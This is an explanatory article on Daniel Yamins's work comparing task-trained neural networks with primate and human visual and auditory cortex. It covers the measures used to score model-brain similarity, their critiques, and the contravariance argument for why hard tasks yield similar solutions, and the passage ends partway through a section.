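# What Daniel Yamins's work implies about whether AI systems resemble minds

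## How networks trained on tasks came to predict brain activity

Daniel Yamins is a neuroscientist and computer scientist at Stanford University who compares artificial neural networks with the brain. In 2014, while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he, the neuroscientist James DiCarlo, and their colleagues showed that a network built only to recognize objects also predicted how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures.

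Researchers have since found similar matches for hearing and for many newer networks. Some conclude that brains and machines facing the same task arrive at the same solution, or even that machines may share something of our minds. How well the experiments support such broad conclusions depends first on what they measured, and most of them studied vision.

### The visual system and the networks that model it

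Monkeys and humans recognize objects using a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual stream. Signals from the eye reach the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to edges of particular orientations. The signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. A simple classifier can use IT activity to identify the kind of object an animal is looking at, even when the object has turned, moved or changed size. Classifiers that use V1 activity handle such changes poorly. Before 2014, neuroscientists had good models of V1 but weak ones of V4 and IT.

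A convolutional network is also a chain of stages, called layers. Each layer passes a set of small filters over its input, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the patch beneath it. The layer sets sums below a threshold to zero, pools neighboring values by taking their average or maximum, rescales the result and passes it to the next layer. Units in deeper layers thus respond to larger parts of the image and to more complex patterns. Engineers took this design partly from what physiologists had found in V1, so the networks resembled the brain in some ways from the start. But a network applies the same filter weights everywhere in the image, which Yamins and DiCarlo think the brain is unlikely to do, since it seems to have no place to keep a master copy. They defend the shortcut by arguing that visual experience is much the same across the visual field and would make the brain's own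 weights converge.

For every image, the units of a layer produce a pattern of activity. That pattern is the layer's representation of the image, and a brain area has one too; the word implies nothing about experience. To compare the two, researchers show both systems the same images and fit a linear mapping, which treats each recorded neuron as a weighted sum of model units:

r(x) ≈ c₁m₁(x) + c₂m₂(x) + … + cₙmₙ(x)

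Here r(x) is the neuron's response to image x, and m₁(x) to mₙ(x) are the activities of the model's units. Researchers fit the weights c to one set of images and then predict the neuron's responses to images they held back. The squared correlation between the predicted and recorded responses gives the explained variance.

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so no model can explain all of its variance. The share that repeats sets the noise ceiling, and researchers usually divide a model's explained variance by it. If 80% of a neuron's variance repeats and a model explains 40% of the total, the model scores 50%. Neural predictivity here means how well a model predicts responses to held-back images. Researchers disagree about whether a linear mapping is the right measure, but most of the evidence uses one.

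### The 2014 study

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, used electrode arrays to record from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two awake macaques. They showed the monkeys 5,760 images of three-dimensional objects from eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each object appeared on a randomly chosen natural background, so the background did not indicate the category. In the hardest images, the objects also varied widely in position, size and orientation. Each image was shown for 100 milliseconds, and the team counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared.

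That short window suits a network in which signals only travel forward. Yamins and DiCarlo acknowledge that such networks cannot fully explain brain systems that hold information over time, such as working memory.

The team began with thousands of small candidate networks, each one to three layers deep. A list of 57 parameters fixed each design, including the number of layers, the thresholds, the type of pooling and the range from which the computer drew the filter weights at random. The search at this stage was thus a search over designs. Nobody adjusted the individual weights step by step, as engineers do when they train a network today. The candidates came from three sources:

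- 2,016 designs drawn at random
- 2,043 designs from a search for accuracy at sorting the images into the eight categories
- 1,876 designs from a search for the best match to IT itself

The team measured each candidate's categorization accuracy and how well it predicted neural activity in IT. The correlation between the two was 0.55 among the random designs and 0.78 among those from the search for accuracy. The best categorizers predicted IT as well as the networks chosen for that purpose, but those networks were less accurate at categorization. No single design parameter, such as how much of the image the top units covered, tracked IT predictivity nearly as closely as accuracy did, so the correlation was not a by-product of any one of them.

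Small networks fail on the hardest images, so the team next built a larger one from several deeper components, using an automated search they called hierarchical modular optimization. They ran this search on a separate set of pictures with different objects, categories and backgrounds. The resulting model had four layers and 1,250 output units, and it matched the accuracy of the recorded IT population on the test images. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer just below explained 51.7% in V4.

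Yamins calls this approach goal-driven modeling. Researchers train a network to perform a task, without fitting it to brain data, and only then compare it with the brain. In the 2014 study, the recordings were used only to fit the final linear weights.

Several controls narrow down what the result can mean. The team tested raw pixels, a standard set of computer-vision features, models of V1 and V2, and HMAX, an older model of higher visual cortex, which they trained on the test images to give it an advantage. All fell far short of IT's accuracy on the hard images. Of these, the V2 model predicted V4 best, at 34.1%. A stricter control was a hypothetical observer that knew each image's category perfectly. If the network matched IT merely because both separate chairs from faces, this observer should have matched IT equally well. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than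 the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4.

Yamins and colleagues concluded that the task and the layered design work together and that neither is enough alone. They also compared the network with IT at the level of whole populations, by measuring which images evoke similar responses. After the linear fit, the network matched IT's pattern of similarities almost as closely as one half of the IT sites matched the other, and it still did well on objects and categories left out of the fit. They inferred that much of the variance the network missed may not matter for recognizing objects. That is a reasonable guess, but the network failed to explain more than half of the explainable variance at the typical IT site.

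### Which layers match which areas

The middle of the network matched V4 best and the top matched IT, although nobody had designed the middle to resemble V4. Later work extended this order down to V1. *STSBench*, a dataset paper on a neighboring visual pathway, summarizes the pattern as early layers predicting V1 and later layers predicting V4 and IT.

A similar order appears in people. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) compared human brain activity with DINOv3, a family of vision networks from Meta that learn from images without labels. DINOv3 is a transformer, a design that relates distant parts of an image to one another and builds in fewer assumptions about vision than convolution does. The study used functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and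 magnetoencephalography, which tracks the brain's magnetic fields over milliseconds. The farther a brain region lay from V1, the deeper the layer that predicted it best tended to be, with a correlation of 0.38. Layer depth matched the timing of brain responses more closely, with early layers best predicting early responses and deep layers late ones. That correlation is 0.96 in the paper's text and 0.84 in a figure caption.

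The order has exceptions. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks of one design trained on many different tasks. V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1 did, but both areas matched the same layer when the network was untrained or had been trained to find two-dimensional edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points. Before DINOv3 was trained, its order ran backwards, and its deepest layers tended to match the earliest brain responses. A network therefore needs suitable training as well as stacked layers to produce the order.

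A network can predict activity in the brain's visual areas accurately without learning a hierarchy. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained two kinds of network directly on brain activity from V1 to V4. A network with a single chain of layers, which predicted all four areas jointly, learned a hierarchy. A network with a separate branch for each area also predicted the activity accurately, but did not learn one. Yamins and DiCarlo had left open whether layers and areas correspond one to one. Many current networks have dozens of layers, far more than the ventral stream has areas, so the correspondence is best read as a tendency for earlier layers to match earlier areas and later layers to match later ones.

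### What untrained networks already predict

A network with random weights predicts some brain activity before it has learned anything. In the study by Raugel and colleagues, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over voxels, was 0.03 before the network was trained on images and 0.09 afterward. The untrained network therefore reached about a third of the final score.

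Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* that fully convolutional networks matched the monkey ventral stream well even before training, whereas transformers matched it poorly at first and needed much more data to catch up. Training improved the match most in the higher visual areas and least in V1 and V2.

It is unclear whether training improves a network's match to V1 at all. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), a single pass through the training images cut a small network's match to human V1 by 25% to 90%, depending on the learning rule, while its match to object-selective cortex tended to rise slightly. The experimental set-up can produce part of such an effect. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network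 matched V1 better than a trained one on large images, but the two scored about the same (0.046 and 0.045) on images of the size used in training. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces the ranking to another technical choice. Many networks rescale their activity using running averages gathered during training. An untrained network has none, so the experimenter must choose a substitute. When scores are this close to zero, these choices can determine which network matches V1 better.

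Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, compared trained and random networks on human visual areas from V1 to V4. In some cases the two predicted responses about equally well but captured different components of the brain's activity. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), the advantage of trained networks over random ones grew when each neuron's prediction could use only a few model units. A flexible fit over thousands of units can evidently predict much of the response from random features. It follows that a raw predictivity score is weak evidence about learning unless researchers subtract the score of the same network untrained, and that the case for the task's influence is stronger in IT than in V1.

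### Hearing, and learning without labels

Yamins and DiCarlo expected the method to work for other senses. In 2018 Alexander Kell, Yamins, Josh McDermott and colleagues applied it to hearing. They trained a network to recognize spoken words and musical genres and found that it predicted activity in human auditory cortex better than a standard model built from sound filters. Its middle layers best matched primary auditory cortex and its deeper layers best matched the regions beyond it, much as in vision.

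The training was harder to defend as biology. The usual method is backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and passes corrections back from the last layer to the first. It needs the right answer, or label, for every example, and a large network may need millions of examples. Yamins and DiCarlo acknowledged in 2016 that the cortex probably does not run exact backpropagation, and that no infant or monkey receives anywhere near that many labels. If the match to the brain had depended on labels, the goal-driven account of how the brain came to be as it is would have been seriously weakened.

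In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang, Yamins and colleagues trained networks by self-supervision, in which the learning signal comes from the images themselves. For example, a network might be trained to produce similar activity for two crops of one photograph. These networks predicted activity in V1, V4 and IT about as well as networks trained with labels did. Training on video from cameras worn on infants' heads gave roughly comparable results. Predicting brain activity therefore doesn't depend on labels, which answers the objection about them. The objection to backpropagation remains, since the self-supervised networks use it too.

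DiCarlo's group has since studied learning in adult animals. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) use the same kind of task optimization to predict how IT changes after monkeys train on objects.

### Whether better performance still means better prediction

The 2014 correlation suggested that as engineers built better object recognizers, those networks would also become better models of IT. This held for some years. Then, in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from IT in two monkeys. They found that the more accurate networks were on ImageNet, the standard photograph-sorting test, the worse they predicted the recordings. They saw the same trade-off in three datasets on Brain-Score, a public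 leaderboard that ranks models by their match to the brain. Self-supervision, extra training data and transformer designs did not remove it.

Their new recordings are limited because they came from patches of IT selected for responding to faces, which ImageNet does not include as a category, and because each monkey saw only 14 different images, though at many positions. The Brain-Score data do not have these weaknesses, which makes the trend harder to dismiss. Maps of which parts of an image the neurons responded to suggested a reason for the trend. The most accurate networks relied on backgrounds, while the neurons responded to faces, objects and the context around faces. When Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to rely on the image regions that people consider important, those networks predicted IT better than any of the others, though they still explained only 50% to 60% of the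 variance.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that models on the Brain-Score leaderboard matched IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then worse as accuracy rose further. At the turning point, models explained roughly half of the variance in IT. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. Brain-Score includes the same IT recordings that Yamins used in 2014, so a change of brain data cannot explain the reversal on Brain-Score.

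Networks downloaded from public collections differ in many ways at once, however, and accuracy is only one of them. Gokce and Schrimpf dealt with this by training more than 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the number of parameters and the number of images under controlled conditions. They scored each network on V1, V2, V4 and IT, and also on behavior, meaning how closely its confusions between objects resembled those of primates. With C for the computation spent on training, in units of 10 trillion operations, their fitted curves were:

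Neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

Behavioral match = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

As C grows, the neural match levels off at 0.48, while the behavioral match keeps rising toward 1. The 0.48 is a normalized correlation, so its closeness to the 48.5% from 2014 is a coincidence. Self-supervised training produced the same pattern. The forecast of perfect behavioral agreement extrapolates far beyond any network tested, and the benchmark used only 240 images. The benchmark also leaves out adversarial images, which are photographs with changes that are too small for a person to notice but make a network name the wrong object. Yamins and DiCarlo noted early on that these images might reveal a basic flaw in such networks as models of the brain.

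Two large studies of human brains look more favorable to the original idea. Raugel and colleagues trained DINOv3 networks that differed in size, length of training and type of image, and found that all three affected how well the networks matched brain activity. Everyday photographs produced a better match than satellite pictures or microscope images of cells, and regions far from V1, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, needed the most training before the match appeared. But the gains shrank quickly. The network reached half of its final score after about 2% of its training, and going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107.

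Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 594 vision networks and 36 language models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The language models received captions of the same photographs. The team compared how similar the photographs were to one another in each model and in the brain, rather than fitting a linear mapping. Models that performed better matched the brain more closely, with a correlation between performance and brain match of 0.53 for vision and 0.89 for language. Larger models tend to perform better, and the same team's later *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories* reports that the correlations fall to 0.31 and 0.54 after controlling for model size. For vision, performance then accounts for about a tenth of the remaining variation in how well models match the brain.

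These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Shen and colleagues included many weak networks along with strong ones, and a correlation across that range can be positive even if the match stops improving near the top. Their best fit for language models is a logarithmic curve, steep at first and then flatter. They also used human brain scans, which average over many thousands of neurons, whereas Linsley and colleagues recorded from one area of the monkey brain with electrodes. The evidence for a plateau in the monkey ventral stream is good, because the plateau remains when training is controlled. A decline is less certain, because it appears among ready-made networks, while Gokce and Schrimpf saw the match level off without falling. Either way, the strong correlation of 2014 described networks that were still poor at the task, and task performance no longer identifies the most brain-like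 model among networks that are good at it.

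## What a match between a model and a brain shows

A high neural predictivity score is not a reliable measure of how closely a model works like the brain. Very different networks often score about the same, and a network can raise its score in ways that have little to do with its similarity to the brain.

### Why a high score can mislead

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared networks of varied design with activity in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Fitting, which reweights a network's features to suit the brain data, then improved the match by another 124%. The networks had evidently learned useful features, but in proportions unlike the brain's. After fitting, all of them predicted IT activity well, so their scores gave little reason to prefer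 one design over another.

A network's effective dimensionality may also affect how well it matches a brain. This is roughly the number of independent patterns of activity needed to account for most of the variance in a representation. With more of these patterns, a linear mapping has more to combine when predicting brain activity. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks with higher effective dimensionality predicted monkey IT and human visual cortex better, even after controlling for the number of units, the depth of the layer and the type of training. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that networks may therefore rank highest without processing images as the cortex does.

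Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply that the pattern is not general. They cite studies of human visual and auditory cortex in which dimensionality did not explain the scores, and a low-dimensional network that is very good at predicting activity in the rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, point to the order in which layers match brain areas, which high dimensionality alone would not produce. This is a good argument that dimensionality is not the whole explanation, but it leaves open how much dimensionality contributes when two networks differ in their scores for the same area.

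### Other ways to measure similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with a brain without any fitting. Researchers show both systems the same images and, within each system, calculate the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of images. This gives one table of distances for the model and another for the brain, and the correlation between the tables is the RSA score. The score is high if images that produce similar patterns in one system also produce similar patterns in the other, even if the systems' individual units respond differently.

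Soft matching, which Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams introduced in 2023, compares individual units. It looks for the pairing that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in one system and unit j in the other, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of the matching assigned to that pair. Every unit within a system has the same total share, so the method can compare populations of different sizes.

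The measures can disagree. Suppose, for example, that one system has two unrelated units, x and y, that vary equally, and another has the units x + y and x − y. A linear mapping recovers each system perfectly from the other. RSA with ordinary distances also gives a perfect score, because every distance grows by the same factor. Soft matching gives only about 0.71, because no unit in one system behaves quite like a unit in the other.

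A model can also score well on RSA while relying on different features from the brain. Marin Dujmović, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues trained a network on photographs, each with a small added patch of pixels whose position revealed the object's category. The network learned to classify the photographs by the patch. When the researchers arranged the patches so that the distances between them corresponded to the distances between categories in macaque IT, the network's RSA score rose to that of networks trained on ordinary photographs. In further work, such networks also predicted IT activity much better through a linear mapping when the test images contained the patches. Features also occur together in ordinary photographs, such as an animal's shape and the texture of its fur, so a model that responds to one can predict neurons that respond to the other.

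Ansh Soni and colleagues found in 2024 that the choice of measure strongly affects what researchers conclude about networks and brains. Feather and colleagues see more agreement among measures, at least on broad trends across network designs and training goals. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice should matter less for networks that solve hard tasks. Models' rankings also depend on which brain recordings are used. Bowers and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.42 between models' scores on two V1 datasets on the Brain-Score leaderboard. One small network scored 0.783 on the first dataset, placing it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, placing it outside the top 110.

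### Comparing a model as one would compare another animal

In 2021 Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, and Yamins proposed a principled way to choose a measure. They built on a requirement from the philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan that the parts, activities and organization of an explanatory model must map onto those of the real mechanism. Cao and Yamins added two conditions. The model must run, meaning it must take in new inputs of the kind the animal receives and produce the behavior in question. Its parts must also map onto an animal's brain through the same kind of transformation that maps one animal's brain onto another's.

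The second condition is based on the fact that no two monkeys have the same visual cortex. A neuron in one monkey's IT usually has no exact counterpart in another's, but a weighted sum of the other monkey's neurons may predict its responses. If researchers need weighted sums to relate two monkeys, they can fairly use them to relate a model to a monkey. If two monkeys match more closely than that, weighted sums are too lenient a test of the model. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies the same conditions to language models to assess whether they can explain how people process language.

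Cao and Yamins gave two reasons for starting with linear mappings. First, a linear mapping cannot turn one stage of visual processing into the next, because the stages differ nonlinearly. Second, recordings show that, up to a linear mapping, V4 in one monkey resembles V4 in another more than it resembles IT in the same monkey. But they acknowledged that nobody had recorded enough neurons to know whether linear mappings are right, and that such mappings are probably somewhat too loose. For example, a mixture of edge detectors need not be an edge detector, so a linear mapping can lose the most characteristic feature of V1.

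The standard rules out some models that perform well. In theory, a huge network with a single hidden layer can approximate what a deep network does, but it has no series of stages to map onto V1, V4 and IT. A model can meet the standard and still differ from the brain in many ways. Cao and Yamins do not expect a drug that affects a brain to affect a network, and their models leave out the timing of individual spikes. They consider such details irrelevant if the model can perform and predict the capacity under study without them. A match therefore supports a claim about that capacity, such as recognizing objects at a glance, at the level of neurons' firing rates.

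### Finding the right mapping

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, a team that includes Cao and Yamins, turned this standard into a procedure. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. A good candidate should predict the same brain area well across animals while keeping different areas apart. They measured the combination of the two with a silhouette score:

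s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is an area's average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and b is its average dissimilarity to other areas. The score approaches 1 when an area closely resembles its counterparts but not other areas.

The team first tested the candidates on simulated animals, in which they could record every unit. These were copies of a network that models mouse visual cortex, each trained from different random starting weights and with the images in a different order. Linear mappings between the copies did only moderately well in the middle layers because of how each unit computes its output. It adds up its weighted inputs, then passes the sum t through an activation function, here ln(1 + eᵗ). At every layer, the sums in one copy were close to a linear mapping of those in another. The activation function made this relationship less linear, but it became nearly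 linear again in the next layer's sums. Thobani and colleagues call this repeated divergence and re-convergence "zippering."

They then built a mapping that follows the same steps. It undoes the activation function in one copy, applies a linear mapping, and reapplies the function to predict the other copy. This predicted responses much better than a linear mapping alone. A far more flexible seven-layer network, fitted to a million response patterns, did not do substantially better, so there was probably little left to gain. Electrodes record firing rates, which correspond to a unit's output after the activation function, so a plain linear mapping may understate how similar two brains are.

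Researchers had suspected a trade-off between strict measures, which would distinguish mechanisms better, and flexible ones, which would predict better. In the simulation, soft matching did worse than the zippering method at both, because it often failed to identify the same layer in two copies. The seven-layer network identified the same layer but blurred the differences between layers.

The results on real brains were similar but less clear. The team used recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice, which had seen 118 stimuli 50 times each. Soft matching again gave the worst predictions, linear mapping did better, and an approximate version of zippering did best. In human fMRI, with 1,000 photographs and seven visual areas, linear mapping did best, and zippering offered no noticeable gain. Thobani and colleagues suggest that fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the activation function.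 If so, the best mapping depends on the recording method as well as the brain.

### Mapping in both directions

Researchers usually predict brain activity from the model, but not the reverse. Thobani and colleagues do both, because when two animals are compared, each one's brain activity can be used to predict the other's.

Suppose a brain has two units, x and y, and a model has x, y and an unrelated unit z. The model predicts both brain units perfectly, so its average score is 1. In the other direction, the brain predicts the model's x and y perfectly but explains none of z, so the average is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or two thirds. The usual one-way test measures only how well the model predicts the brain, so this model would score 1 however many unrelated units it had.

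The choice of mapping matters for topographic networks, which Yamins helped develop. Such a network gives each unit a position on a simulated sheet of cortex, and its training encourages neighboring units to respond alike. Earlier work found that a network best reproduced the layout of visual cortex when its training encouraged this similarity to a moderate degree. One-to-one matching of units could distinguish the responses of such a network from those of ordinary networks, but a one-way linear mapping could not.

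Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison with human fMRI data from the higher ventral stream. The models still scored nearly the same at predicting the brain. When the brain was used to predict the models, their scores differed widely, by much more than with soft matching, and topographic networks with moderate pressure scored highest. One reading is that ordinary networks contain more features like z, which help them perform their task but have no counterpart in the brain.

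That reading depends on how much of the brain the researchers measured. If they record only x in the example above, the brain-to-model score falls from two thirds to one third, although neither system has changed. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that sampling only some neurons may affect results in the brain-to-model direction. They also cannot correct for noise in the responses they predict from, which in this direction are noisy fMRI voxels. The evidence for topographic networks thus comes mainly from the direction whose statistics are less settled, though soft matching and the earlier work on layout support the same conclusion.

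The team acknowledges other limits. The differences produced by random starts may not resemble the real differences between animals. The team compared a handful of known mappings without searching for the best one, and relied on existing maps of the boundaries between brain areas. They also suspect that the true class is stricter than the zippering method. Individual units in different networks, and probably in different brains, often share response patterns that a linear mapping can mix together.

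### Behavior that the scores miss

Besides objecting to the choice of mapping, Bowers and colleagues argue that one system can predict another perfectly yet work differently, as a digital clock does with a mechanical one. They want researchers to test models with controlled experiments, changing one feature of an image to see whether people and networks respond alike.

One experiment used pictures with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. People call the picture a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet often go by the texture. In another, researchers added to each photograph a single pixel that gave away the category. Networks learned to rely on the pixel even when people could hardly see it. Networks also tend to make mistakes on different images than people do. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of networks and people trial by trial, agreement was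 close to chance, even for a network with one of the highest behavioral scores on Brain-Score. Training on far more images later improved the agreement but left a substantial gap. Bowers and colleagues conclude that such networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues tested the same issue from the model's side in 2023. They took a natural image or sound and generated a new one that produced matching activity at a chosen layer of a network, so the later layers also responded to the two in the same way. People often could not recognize the new stimulus, especially when it was matched at a late layer. Other networks often failed to recognize it too, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that other networks detect. Measuring neural predictivity on ordinary photographs cannot reveal these mismatches, because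 the photographs do not include such stimuli.

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) replied to Bowers in *Let's move forward*. They argue that a model of vision must be able to take in any image, and that separate models for separate illusions cover almost none of what people see. They agree that no current network is a perfect model but maintain that Bowers and colleagues offer no better one. They had also begun adding the psychological experiments to Brain-Score. On the first, which tests whether people use the overall arrangement of an object's parts, some networks fell within the range of the human data. Of the other studies they examined, two had no human data to compare with, and three measured things such as reaction times, which networks have no standard way to predict.

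This is a fair defense of networks as the best available models that work on any image. It does not answer the argument about confounds, that a network can predict brain activity using features that merely accompany the ones the brain uses. Adding controlled experiments to Brain-Score could help with that, provided that their results are kept separate instead of averaged together.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

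Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its behavior can pass for a person's. Feather and colleagues would also require its internal activity to pass for a brain's. For any chosen measure M, they compare two sets of distances:

Between animals: M(animal i, animal j), for every pair

Between model and animals: M(model, animal i), for every animal

The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model is not systematically farther from the animals than they are from one another. Feather and colleagues recommend using the strictest mapping that suits the question, and they cite the inter-animal approach. They also suggest summarizing a linear fit by the median score across units, to limit the effect of outliers. But when the brain is used to predict the model, the median can hide extra units in the model, as in the example with x, y and z, where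 the median score is 1.

Some models already come close to this standard. The best models of macaque IT reach about 90% of the agreement between animals on a common set of images, and models of mouse visual cortex do nearly as well. A model can come this close and still leave much of an IT neuron's repeatable variance unexplained, because another monkey's neurons don't perfectly predict that neuron's responses either. The best models fall far short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, and they also fall short in studies of human hearing and language.

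Feather and colleagues take the high scores in IT as a sign that the field needs harder datasets. With few neurons or few images, the measured agreement between animals can be lower than the true agreement, which makes the test easier to pass. A small sample can also miss a real difference. A model of one brain area can pass without behaving like the whole animal, but they require a model of a whole brain to match the animal's behavior. They concluded in 2025 that no model yet met that standard.

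## Why a hard task may force similar solutions

No model yet matches a whole brain, but even the partial matches need explaining. Engineers trained the networks on images rather than neural recordings, so it is not obvious why their middle layers resemble V4. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that the brain and the network face the same difficult task and that few kinds of system can perform it. They published the final version in 2024, and two years later Yamins and Nayebi turned the idea into theorems.

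### Why chance is a poor explanation

The argument draws on a debate about whether successful scientific theories are true. According to the "no-miracles" argument, a theory that was nothing like the truth could make accurate predictions only by a wild coincidence. This relies on the assumption that false theories rarely predict well. In the first version of their paper, Cao and Yamins note that the philosopher Colin Howson questioned whether the argument's defenders are justified in making it.

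They therefore look for cases where background knowledge supports it. Their example, from the philosopher Ronald Giere, is the discovery of the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick's model implied a particular pattern of spots on X-ray photographs. Scientists already knew enough about X-rays to judge that a very different molecule would probably have produced a different pattern.

Cao and Yamins think neural responses to new images are hard to predict by luck. They cite controls in which untrained networks, shallower networks, the wrong layers of a trained network, other brain areas and perfect knowledge of each object's category all predicted the neurons worse than the matching layer did. They argue that the most likely explanation is that the task and the layered design shaped both the network and the brain.

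The comparison with DNA is generous, however. Even untrained networks predict some brain activity, and trained networks of varied design predict IT about equally well after fitting, so a good match doesn't identify one particular structure. The argument makes pure coincidence implausible but gives much weaker support to the idea that network and brain share a detailed mechanism.

### Harder tasks have fewer solutions

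If only one narrow range of weight settings lets a network perform a task well, all networks that do so must resemble one another. But if many very different settings work, which of them evolution or training reaches is largely an accident.

Cao and Yamins argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions. A network that only has to tell two simple shapes apart on a plain gray background could measure area, count corners or check a few well-chosen pixels. Those shortcuts fail when it has to sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories, because the same object can appear at any size, angle or position. Far fewer networks can sort the photographs, so one that succeeds is more likely to resemble a brain that can do the same task.

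They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Harder tasks therefore have fewer solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the number of tasks, since fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

Cao and Yamins concede that the principle is a tautology, because adding requirements cannot add solutions. They also call their method a heuristic that will not always work, and they do not claim that any task has a unique solution. The definition leaves many tasks unranked. Recognizing faces and reading words are both difficult, but a system that does one need not do the other, so the definition ranks neither as harder.

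A smaller set of solutions is not necessarily more uniform. The numbers 0 and 100 are only two of the whole numbers from 0 to 100, but they are as far apart as any two of them can be. Only experiments can show whether the solutions to a hard task resemble one another. Ann Huang, Kanaka Rajan and colleagues tested this in 2025 with recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. On harder tasks, networks with different random starting weights developed more similar patterns of activity over time, but their weights differed more. This supports the principle that harder tasks force more similar solutions, but only for activity.

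Neuroscientists often reduce a task to its simplest version so that they can study it cleanly. Cao and Yamins think this can backfire, because a simple task has many solutions and a model may find one that the animal does not use. They recommend difficult, natural tasks both for training models and for comparing them with animals. Another option is to make the network only just large enough for its task. They cite the small circuit fruit flies use to navigate, which appears close to optimal, but add that its lessons may not carry over to larger brains.

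### Four possible evolutionary histories

Even if a brain performs a task well, the task may not explain why the brain is built as it is. Cao and Yamins distinguish four cases:

| Case | What could have evolved | What did evolve | Should a model that solves the task resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One solution, by one evolutionary path | That solution | Yes |
| Convergent | Only similar solutions, by several paths | Similar solutions in distant lineages | Yes |
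| Contingent | Several different solutions | Only one of them | No |
| Multiple | Several different solutions | More than one of them | No |

Fins are an example of convergence. They evolved in several lineages of swimming animals and are alike in the ways that matter for swimming, though they differ in detail.

The contingent case can be hard to distinguish from the unique case. If all primates process objects in much the same way, the task may have required it, or they may have inherited one workable arrangement from a common ancestor. Comparing more primates would not settle which explanation is right. An artificial network can help, because it reaches its solution without that ancestry. Cao and Yamins stress that the best models of the visual cortex came from engineers who wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew little neuroscience.

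That independence is only partial, since the engineers inherited a design that others had based on V1. The match is therefore better evidence of convergence in features learned through training than in features built into the design. Cao and Yamins also acknowledge that evolution works under limits that engineers do not face, including the supply of energy, the speed of biological materials and the way an embryo develops. Where these limits shaped the brain more than the task did, we should not expect a network trained on the task to resemble the brain.

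### From similar layers to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi set out to prove when two networks that perform the same task must be alike. They work with two degrees of similarity. Two layers have weak alignment if a linear map plus a constant turns the activity of one into that of the other:

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

Here z_A(x) and z_B(x) are the weighted sums that input x produces in the two layers, before the activation function. The matrix T and the constants a are the same for every input, and T must not discard any information. Two layers have strong alignment if their individual units match one to one, up to rescaling.

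Strong alignment matters because the responses of single units don't seem to be arbitrary. In 2024 Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams, Josh McDermott and Nancy Kanwisher looked for privileged axes, meaning response directions of single units that recur across systems. They found such axes in both brains and trained networks, for vision and hearing, and the networks' axes tended to match the brains'.

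Yamins and Nayebi trace the match to the activation function. In the earlier example, one layer computes x and y, and the other computes x + y and x − y. The two layers have weak alignment but not strong alignment. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative sums with zero. After ReLU, the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, −1) both produce the activity (0, 0) in the first layer, but they produce (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the second. A linear map could convert the first layer's sums into the second's before ReLU, but no mapping can convert the activity afterward, because it would have to turn (0, 0) into both (0, 0) and (0, 1).

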